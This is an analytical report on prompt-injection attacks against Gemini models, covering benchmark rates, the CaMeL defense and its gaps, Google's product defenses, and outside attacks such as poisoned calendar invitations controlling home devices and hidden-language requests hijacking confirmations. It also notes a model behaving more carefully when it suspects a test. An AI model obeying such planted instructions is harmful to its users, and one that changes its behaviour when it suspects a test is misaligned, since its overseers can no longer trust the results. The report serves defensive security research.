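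In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator thezvi quotes Google's summary that the model resisted prompt injection attacks "in most test scenarios" and significantly outperformed Gemini 3.8 Flash on all tests. He thinks its resistance is possibly the best available. He also complains that Google switched between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the comparison model so that Argon always came out ahead, though his clearest example concerns flattery of users and he doesn't name prompt injection as another. Flash models are Google's cheaper line, so beating 3.8 Flash doesn't show how much a flagship model has improved over earlier flagships.

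The most specific figure comes from the Italian news site Punto Informatico, whose *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that, in tests, the model followed instructions hidden in web pages, code or emails in 0.7% of cases. That is far below the 53.6% and 94.6% that TAP achieved against Gemini 2.5, but Punto Informatico doesn't name the test, and the two kinds of figure may measure very different things.

Shi and colleagues reported the success rate of the best trigger that each method found. A rate averaged over many triggers can be far lower for the same model. If 99 triggers never work and one works 70% of the time, the average is 0.7%, yet an attacker who finds the working trigger can keep using it. The 0.7% would be even weaker evidence of robustness if the triggers came from a fixed collection, as the fall from 92% to 18% on old triggers showed.

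The 2025 rates are for Gemini alone, without outside defenses. In the current product, according to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, classifiers scan retrieved text before it reaches the part of the system that plans the work, and the model's own checks are only one of several layers. A rate measured with all the layers in place would be weak evidence of how well the training worked.

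Newer models may also recognize that they are being tested, a problem that hardly came up in 2025. Thezvi reports that Argon is much more likely to do this than its predecessors, and that the evidence is mixed on how much it affects the results. An invented inbox with a passport number and one strange email is easy to recognize as a test. If the model is more careful when it suspects a test, it will resist attacks better in a simulation than in a real inbox.

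To make the figures comparable, Google could rerun the three attack methods against Argon without outside defenses, using the email and calendar scenarios from 2025, and publish the success rate of the best trigger. The calendar scenario would be more informative if Google has still kept that tool out of the training data. Even then, the test would be less clean than it was for Gemini 2.5. Argon's knowledge cutoff, which thezvi gives as March 2026, is about ten months after Shi and colleagues published the scenario, so its pre-training data may include descriptions of it.

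## CaMeL: limiting what an injected instruction can do

Adversarial fine-tuning made Gemini less likely to follow injected instructions, but the best attack still succeeded more than half the time. In March 2025, two months before Google DeepMind published those results, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed a defense that doesn't depend on the model resisting attacks. Their paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, describes CaMeL (short for CApabilities for MachinE Learning), a Google DeepMind system that uses ordinary software around the language model to limit the damage if an attacker manipulates the model.

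The case for CaMeL rests mainly on an argument that certain actions cannot happen, whatever the attacker writes. An attack success rate could not establish this, because it covers only the attacks that someone tried. The benchmark results mostly show how much useful work the agent can still do.

### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in April 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which is handled by a quarantined model without tools. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called CaMeL the first defense he had seen presented as offering strong guarantees, and said he liked it partly because it extended his own work.

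In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It writes the program before the system fetches any emails or files, so nothing in them can influence the program. When the program needs a detail from a text, such as an address, it calls the quarantined model, which has to return the detail in a specified format. The program stores the answer in a variable whose value the privileged model never sees.

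An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It attaches tags called capabilities to every value. These tags record where a value came from and who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of the system. The interpreter also tracks which values the program computed from which others. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a small function that examines the arguments and their tags and then allows or refuses the call.

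### Sending Bob a document

In the paper's main example, the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model writes a program with five steps:

1. Find the notes of the last meeting.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the document's name.
3. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address.
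4. Fetch the document.
5. Send it to that address.

Suppose an attacker adds a line to the notes telling the assistant to forward the user's whole inbox. The quarantined model may try to obey, but it has no tools, and the program has no step that forwards an inbox.

A cleverer attacker writes that Bob has a new address and gives their own. The program still runs as planned, but step 3 returns the attacker's address. The dual-LLM pattern would send the document there, a flaw that Willison says was new to him. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from the notes. If the policy allows email only to trusted recipients, the interpreter stops at step 5 and asks the user to approve the message.

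The interpreter doesn't detect that the address is false. It would also stop for Bob's real address unless the policy already listed it as trusted. A user who expects the email to go to Bob may approve the false address. The attacker could instead change the document's name. If Bob is allowed to read both documents, every check passes and he receives the wrong one.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divides the guarantee into two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means the agent can make only the tool calls in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's branches the agent takes but can't add one. The second is that the interpreter enforces the policy on every tool call.

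Both parts depend on assumptions. The user's request, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions must be free of attacks, and CaMeL also trusts the output of some tools. The interpreter has to track every value correctly, and the policy has to forbid the harmful action. Without a policy, only control-flow integrity remains, and the document would go to the false address.

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, question CaMeL's assumption that the user's request can be trusted, since an attacker could trick someone into pasting a malicious prompt. They suggest screening requests for suspicious phrases and improbable text. This screening resembles the perplexity filter, which was the weakest of the eight defenses tested on Gemini.

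### Results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, Slack messaging and travel booking. It currently has 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 949 attack tests. In each test, the attacker's instruction is hidden in text that a tool returns. The benchmark records whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

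The first version of the paper reported that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks. The June 2025 revision raised this to 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended system. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks.

Other researchers measured a much larger loss of usefulness. *AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL with OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model and found that it cut the attack success rate from 30.66% to zero, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 63.54% to 29.97%.

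That paper promotes a rival defense, so its authors had little reason to maximize CaMeL's performance. But a weak model is also likely to struggle with CaMeL, because it has to write a correct program without seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL tended to reduce performance less as models improved. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

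AgentDojo's attacks have become too easy to resist to show how much CaMeL protects models like GPT-5.5. In a version of the benchmark adapted for groups of agents, undefended GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't make it immune, since participants in a large competition used adaptive attacks to find weaknesses in every leading model tested.

### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

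A fixed plan works well on AgentDojo because most of its tasks are predictable. For example, an agent can pay a bill saved in a file by reading the file and sending the money. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way.

They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this. The tasks also include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent. The seven-point loss in the original paper therefore probably understates the loss on open-ended work.

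Some requests don't fit the design at all. If a user asks the assistant to carry out the tasks in her manager's email, the steps are in text that the privileged model isn't allowed to read. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), co-written by two of CaMeL's developers, calls this a fundamental limitation.

### The cost of writing and enforcing policies

Debenedetti and colleagues write that prompt injection is still unsolved. They concede that users have to write and maintain the policies, and that users asked for approval too often may start approving everything. Willison doubts that ordinary users can manage this, since he finds such policies hard to write even after two decades in application security.

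Tallam and Miller add that a company with hundreds of tools could end up with hundreds of inconsistent policy functions. They propose a basic check for low-risk reading, a quick confirmation when untrusted data would change the user's own files, and the strictest checks only for actions such as payments. This might reduce interruptions, but they don't test it on CaMeL.

Strict policies also block legitimate work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. One likely reason is that paying a bill means sending money to an account number found in a file, and an attacker would supply an account number the same way. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, so an agent with full protection would probably show larger losses than they measured.

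CaMeLoT tries to reduce wasted work by checking the whole program before it runs. Its rules can restrict the order of events, for example by requiring the agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If a program could break a rule, the software sends the privileged model a description of the problem, and the model tries to repair the program. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

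### Leaks and false answers

Information can also escape through a side channel, which is an indirect signal such as timing or an error. In Tallam and Miller's example, a program reads a secret number and fetches a web page that many times. The requests contain nothing secret, but the website's owner can learn the number by counting them.

Garby and colleagues found a similar problem in CaMeL's own code. When a run fails, software outside the interpreter can start it again without tracking what the failure revealed. If the policy blocks a run only when some fact about a secret is true, whether each attempt fails reveals the answer to one yes-or-no question about the secret. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so 30 well-chosen questions are enough to identify it.

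CaMeL's interpreter also has a gap in how it tracks variables. Suppose a program changes a variable only when the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never happens, and the interpreter doesn't record that the variable depends on the balance. A later step could use the variable to reveal that the balance is high.

An attacker who can only plant text in an email would struggle to exploit either flaw, because the privileged model would have to write a suitable program without reading that text. But both flaws undermine the assumption that the interpreter tracks everything, and nobody has proved that it is sound. CaMeL's developers called formal verification a "crucial direction" for future work. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with computer-checked proofs. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and resisted all but two of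 1,296 attacks.

An attacker can also mislead the user with false text in an answer, which doesn't require a tool call. A document might contain a fake system notice telling the reader to forward a file to an outside address. The quarantined model could copy the notice into its summary, and the user might follow it. CaMeL doesn't check what it shows the user, so Tallam and Miller recommend scanning each answer for suspicious instructions, which would require the kind of detector that CaMeL was supposed to make unnecessary.

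### The guarantee can fail between agents

Several agents that each run CaMeL can still be unsafe together. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents running on GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but the applicant database contained an instruction to email the information to an outsider.

The first agent read the database and passed the text to a coordinating agent, which had it summarized. Both agents handled the text as untrusted data. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added an email to the plan. A policy might not have caught this, because the text had lost its tags by then.

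The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter blocks any instruction that contains tool output, and the data keeps its tags. The table shows attack success rates on a version of AgentDojo adapted for groups of agents.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
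| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every successful attack in the middle column exploited the handover between agents. The rates are low, but the attack goals come from AgentDojo, a benchmark for single agents, and an attacker who targeted the handover might succeed much more often.

### Agents that click on a screen

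CaMeL's policies work best when a tool has a clear purpose, such as sending email. Some agents instead operate a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking. The same click can log a user in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer, so the click alone gives a policy little basis for allowing or blocking it.

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to computer-use agents by having the privileged model write a plan that covers many possible screens. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the agents kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without the defense.

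The extra branches also give an attacker more ways to misdirect the agent. For example, an advertisement can imitate a cookie notice. The plan already includes a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website. This doesn't violate control-flow integrity, because the agent never leaves its plan. Foerster and colleagues call it branch steering. They tried checking the screenshot against the page's code and asking a second model for confirmation, but attacks could get around either check.

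*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes COBRA, which checks the requests that an agent's actions send to websites and other services. It can distinguish between operations on the same site, but it cannot yet check the meaning of free text or detect a harmful effect behind a valid request.

### Compared with training the model

CaMeL guarantees a narrow property, while adversarial fine-tuning measurably improved the model's general behavior. In the calendar test on Gemini, a correct CaMeL program would read the invitation, summarize it and show the result. No trigger could add a step that copied the passport number into the event, which TAP's triggers usually made the trained model do. But the invitation could still make CaMeL's summary false. Training might help with that, and it also works for tasks that can't be planned in advance, though it guarantees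 nothing in either case. The two approaches can be used together, since a quarantined model trained to ignore injected instructions should return fewer false addresses.

### Use in Google's products

The closest known use of CaMeL in a Google product is the User Alignment Critic in Chrome's agent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the critic as a separate Gemini model that reviews each action the agent proposes and can veto it. The critic sees information about the action but no unfiltered web content. Parker, a member of Chrome's security team, says the design was "inspired partially" by the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL, and Google Cloud says much the same about the critic in Chrome's auto browse feature.

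However, Chrome's planning model reads web pages while deciding what to do, so Parker calls it inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. Unlike CaMeL, which isolates the model that writes the plan, Chrome isolates the critic that checks it. The critic is therefore closer to the user-instruction classifier in the Gemini tests. CaMeL's guarantee of control-flow integrity doesn't apply to Chrome, because an injected instruction can change the agent's plan and stopping the resulting action may depend on another model's judgment.

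## Defenses in Google's products and tests by outsiders

The lab tests measured Gemini in invented conversations, with at most one or two defenses added. In a product, an injected instruction also has to get past the software around the model. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes that software for the Gemini app and for Gemini in Workspace, Google's set of office programs. The post gives no attack success rates, so most of the evidence on how well Gemini withstands attacks in products comes from researchers outside Google.

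### One malicious email, layer by layer

A stranger might send an email with hidden text telling Gemini to collect details from the user's other messages and send them to an outside web address. Gmail may block the email before it arrives. Google says Gmail automatically stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure doesn't measure how often it stops prompt injections, which can be hidden in ordinary-looking mail.

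If the email arrives and the user asks about her inbox, classifiers scan the retrieved messages for malicious instructions. They can remove a malicious email and let Gemini answer from the rest, or block the answer. An email that passes reaches the model with reminders to do the user's task and ignore any instructions in the email. The model has also had adversarial fine-tuning.

If Gemini follows the email's instructions anyway, it might write a link or an image address that contains the stolen details. An app that displayed the image would request it from the attacker's server, which would send the details without a click from the user. Gemini's software therefore doesn't display images from outside addresses. It also removes suspicious links, which it identifies with Safe Browsing, Google's service for detecting dangerous websites. Gemini asks the user to confirm some risky actions, such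 as deleting a calendar event. When these defenses stop an attack, the user sees a notice with a link to a help page.

Three of these layers have counterparts in Google DeepMind's experiments. The fine-tuning is the same training that the lab measured on Gemini 2.5. The reminders resemble the closing warning, one of the two defenses that worked best on Gemini 2.0, though Google says only that the reminders surround the content. The classifiers resemble the lab's detectors more loosely. Google trained them on attacks it had collected with outside researchers' help, and was still introducing them in June 2025. False alarms were the main drawback of the lab's detectors, but Google hasn't published a false-alarm rate for the classifiers.

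Link filtering, confirmation and notices come from ordinary software security. A rule against displaying outside images works no matter how persuasive the email is, an advantage it shares with CaMeL. Link filtering and confirmation are less certain, because Safe Browsing may not recognize an attacker's new website, and a confirmation helps only if the user understands what she is approving.

### How Google finds and repairs weaknesses

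In April 2026, Google described how it updates these defenses for Workspace. It collects new attacks from four sources:

- human red teams, which imitate attacks on realistic users
- automated red teaming
- the AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays outsiders who report weaknesses
- public reports, including social media posts, press releases and blogs

The reward program also includes live events where invited researchers attack features before release. Google staff reproduce each reported attack, check whether it is new and assign it to a team. A tool called Simula then generates variants of the attack for training and testing.

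Engineers can quickly change a rule, for example to block a particular text pattern, but updating a classifier takes longer because it needs retraining. They can also rewrite the security reminders or add the new attacks to Gemini's training.

Google tests how well a defense works by simulating attacks on programs such as Gmail and Docs with and without it. The published results on Gemini 2.5's adversarial fine-tuning lacked this kind of comparison. But Google gives no figures from these tests, and the simulated attacks are variants of ones it already knows. The engineers keep some variants out of the training data, but those may rely on the same tricks as the rest. Like the lab's static tests, these comparisons could therefore make a defense look more effective than it is.

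### Agents that browse and run code

Chrome's agent needs tighter limits because it can act on websites where the user is logged in. Besides the critic that reviews each action, Parker describes restrictions on which websites the agent may use for a task. One list contains sites the agent can read, and another contains sites where it can also click and type. Software that doesn't process web content decides whether to add a site.

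If a user asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe, it needs the recipe site and a grocery shop, but not her bank. If a comment under the recipe tells the agent to open the bank's website, the software should block this, even if the model tries to follow the instruction. The restriction doesn't help against a false product review in the grocery shop, because the shop is on the list. Chrome is therefore also meant to ask the user before completing a purchase. The first version was simpler and kept only the list of sites where the agent could both read and act.

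Chrome also uses spotlighting, which attacks adapted to it usually overcame in the lab. Those results are a reason not to rely on spotlighting alone, but they don't measure how much it adds to the other layers. Google tests the layers together using software that builds malicious websites, starting from attacks written by researchers. Engineers use the attacks' success rates to check every change, but Parker doesn't publish them. Outsiders can earn up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach.

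More recently, Google described the defenses of a Gemini agent that can browse the web, run code and work with a user's files. By default, the agent browses and runs code on an isolated virtual machine. Fixed rules limit which outside addresses it can contact, because no detector catches every injection. A separate checker compares each consequential action with the user's request and the steps taken so far. The checker can ask for confirmation even if the user has told Gemini to always allow a tool. When the agent reaches a sign-in page, it hands control of the browser to the user.

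Before launch, Google's red teams planted prompt injections in documents, emails and web pages. They tried to make the agent leak data, skip confirmations, reveal its instructions and misuse its virtual machine. Google says it turns the findings into automated tests, but it doesn't disclose how many attacks worked.

### Calendar invitations that controlled a home

The most detailed outside demonstration came before most of these defenses. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. They put triggers in the titles of calendar invitations and the subject lines of emails. When the user asked about upcoming events or recent messages, the assistant read the trigger.

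The attacker needed the victim's email address but no special hardware or knowledge of the model's internals. An invitation from a stranger may not appear in the calendar automatically, depending on the user's settings. One from a former friend or colleague could be more likely to appear, because the calendar may already treat them as a known sender.

Google had tried to prevent one part of the assistant from starting another. For example, the part that reads the calendar couldn't directly operate the lights. But its output went to a central model that could use all the tools. The researchers got around the restriction by using their triggers to tell the central model to wait and act after the user's next ordinary reply, such as a thank-you.

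The researchers rated 14 scenarios, considering both the possible harm and how easy the attack was.

| Rating | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening windows at home, stealing email data, spreading a worm by email |
| Very high | Stealing meeting titles, phishing |
| High | Abusive messages, switching on a boiler, controlling lights, finding the user's location |
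| Medium | Spam, deleting or adding calendar events, downloading a file |
| Low | Planting disinformation in the assistant's long-term memory |

Nassi and colleagues say they demonstrated all 14 threats, but their descriptions support only 11. For the other three, they argue that phishing would work because they had made Gemini recommend a link of their choice, argue that a worm would work based on the theft of email data, and cite an earlier demonstration by Johann Rehberger for the disinformation scenario. They also say 73% of the threats rated high or above, but the ratings they list give 10 of 14, or 71%.

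The researchers rated how likely each attack was by averaging scores from 0 to 3 on six factors, including the equipment, expertise and preparation time required. Most of the attacks scored 2.5, above the threshold of 2.4 for "very likely", but that rating doesn't mean that an attack usually succeeds. The researchers don't report how many attempts failed, so the videos prove that the attacks were possible but not how reliable they were.

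### Google's response and the remaining risk

The researchers reported the attacks through the reward program on February 22, 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop defenses and met the researchers in March. It then required confirmation for more actions, improved its handling of suspicious links and deployed classifiers for injected instructions. Google says it released these changes to all users before the paper appeared and tested them against the original attacks and many variations.

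Google calls the attack techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks on a working product. The researchers note that the defenses described in Google's June post were either ineffective or not yet in use during their study. Their results are therefore evidence about Gemini in early 2025 and can't show whether the later defenses work.

Nassi and colleagues estimate that suitable defenses would reduce every risk to medium or lower. They didn't test this, and the defenses they considered only partly match the ones Google deployed. They assume that an attacker would need expert knowledge, a cluster of specialized processors and several months of preparation. This lowers the likelihood score to 1.17, just under the 1.2 threshold for "unlikely". If preparation took less than a month, the score would be 1.33 and the worst threats would be rated high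 again.

The lab tests give some reason to doubt the assumptions, since strong triggers against Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to develop. But those triggers only had to get past the model, and getting past a whole product could cost much more.

### A yes to the wrong question

A later attack targeted the confirmation step that Google had just strengthened. *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that researchers at SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, had found a way to inject instructions through Android notifications. SafeBreach had reported the weakness to Google in August 2025, two months after the post about layered defenses, according to *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

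The attack could get a user to approve an action without knowing it. A message might ask a harmless question in the user's language and hide the real request in a language she couldn't read. With the voice assistant, the attacker could put the request in a link that Gemini didn't read aloud. When the user answered yes to the harmless question, Gemini treated her answer as permission for the hidden request. The researchers warned that attackers could use this to control home devices or secretly change phone numbers in the user's contacts.

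IT之家 reports that Google reduced the risk in mid-November by improving its content classifiers. The changes may stop the known messages, but new wording could evade the classifiers. A confirmation box written by ordinary software, showing the exact action in the user's own language, would address the weakness more directly because the attacker couldn't choose the question.

In September 2026, Schoon (2026), in *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago*, reported that Gemini had gained access to outside companies during a test in May. Gemini was the attacker, so the incident isn't evidence of how well the model resists injections.

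### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

Unlike demonstrations, public competitions measure how often attacks succeed. The security company Gray Swan ran one from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with Google DeepMind among the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in simulated workplaces, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. The organizers hid the models' names, and participants competed for $171,800 in prizes.

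Indirect attacks had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. These rates seem to have a different denominator from the totals, since 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4%. That is within the range of 1.47% to 6.49% per model that Gray Swan published. The comparison between direct and indirect attacks is therefore more useful than either percentage alone.

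One attack template was especially effective on Google's models. An attacker who changed only the harmful task could reuse it successfully in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The organizers then replayed successful attacks on models that hadn't taken part, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found it no more robust than the earlier Gemini models, although it could reason before answering. This seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 2.5 resisted injections better than 2.0. But Google DeepMind tested the Flash version, and the competition mixed injections with direct attacks, which the new training may not have helped against. The version of 2.5 Pro that the organizers tested may also have predated some of that training.

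### Gemini 2.5 Pro comes last

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition that tested only indirect attacks. The US and UK government AI institutes took part, along with employees of several AI companies, but Google was not among the partners named in the paper. In total, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

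An attack usually succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful without the user noticing. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker has sent an email instructing the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. This is close to what the user requested, so a checker that looks for unrelated actions might miss it.

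Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts and at least once in all 37 scenarios that counted. The lowest rate was 0.5%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which failed in 13 scenarios. An attack also had to be concealed to count as a success. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those passed the concealment test.

Gemini was most vulnerable when it operated a computer by looking at screenshots. In that setting 16.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 8.9% when it used ordinary tools. Google DeepMind's published injection tests covered only text in emails and calendar events, so they couldn't have revealed this difference.

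The rates don't show how often attacks would succeed on real users. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, which made their task easier. They also chose which models to attack, and a few skilled people contributed many of the successes. But Dziemian and colleagues found no clear connection between the number of people who attacked a model and the rate at which attacks on it succeeded, so differences in the number of attackers probably don't explain Gemini's position.

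### How Gemini 3 Pro compares

Gemini 3 Pro was not part of the competition, but Dziemian and colleagues later tested it on 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model. These worked on Gemini 3 Pro 16% of the time and on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time.

Some of the attackers had targeted Gemini 2.5 Pro, which makes the comparison unfair to that older model but can't account for the whole gap. The collection contained at most nine attacks per model for each of the 41 scenarios, so at most 369 were aimed at Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing them would still leave a rate of at least 36% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and at most 19% for Gemini 3 Pro.

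The newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, therefore probably resists these injection attacks better. But nobody had a chance to adapt an attack to it, and adapted attacks can succeed far more often. In the tests for *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, it also carried out 2.5% of openly malicious requests that came from its own user rather than from an injection, while the other models refused them all.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of up to 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 on a Gray Swan benchmark, much higher than the 16% figure. The article doesn't specify which of the two models reached 92%, and its chart came from Anthropic, whose own model did best.

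The success rate in that benchmark also rises sharply with the number of attempts. A single strong attack worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, but an attacker with 10 attempts succeeded in 33.6% and one with 100 attempts in 63%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed over 99% of the time, so the 63% figure suggests that some scenarios were much harder than others. A success rate for Gemini 3 Pro is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had.

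### Where the outside results fit Google's

The competition counted every attempt, including the failed ones that led to a working attack, while Google DeepMind reported only the success rate of the best trigger. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% in the competition is therefore not directly comparable with the 53.6% and 94.6% that the best attacks achieved on Gemini 2.5 Flash in Google DeepMind's tests.

When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro, about half or more worked again. This rate is closer to what Google DeepMind measured, and it is consistent with a model that resists most first attempts but has weaknesses an attacker can use repeatedly.

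The outside tests also support Google DeepMind's warning that more capable models aren't automatically more secure. In the 2026 competition, the correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and the success rate of attacks against it was −0.31, too weak to rule out chance with only 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

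Google compared Gemini 2.5 mainly with its own earlier models, so Gemini 2.5 could have improved on 2.0 and still been easier to attack than the OpenAI and Anthropic models it faced in the competition. The competition's results are more useful to someone choosing between assistants, but they cover the models without the filters and confirmations in Google's products.

Outsiders have shown that particular attacks on the complete products worked before Google fixed the flaws. Google has described its defenses for these products but hasn't published their success rates. Its Workspace posts also don't include the number of injections its filters find in real mail. A high number could mean that attacks are common or that the filters raise many false alarms, so Google would also need to publish the false-alarm rate.
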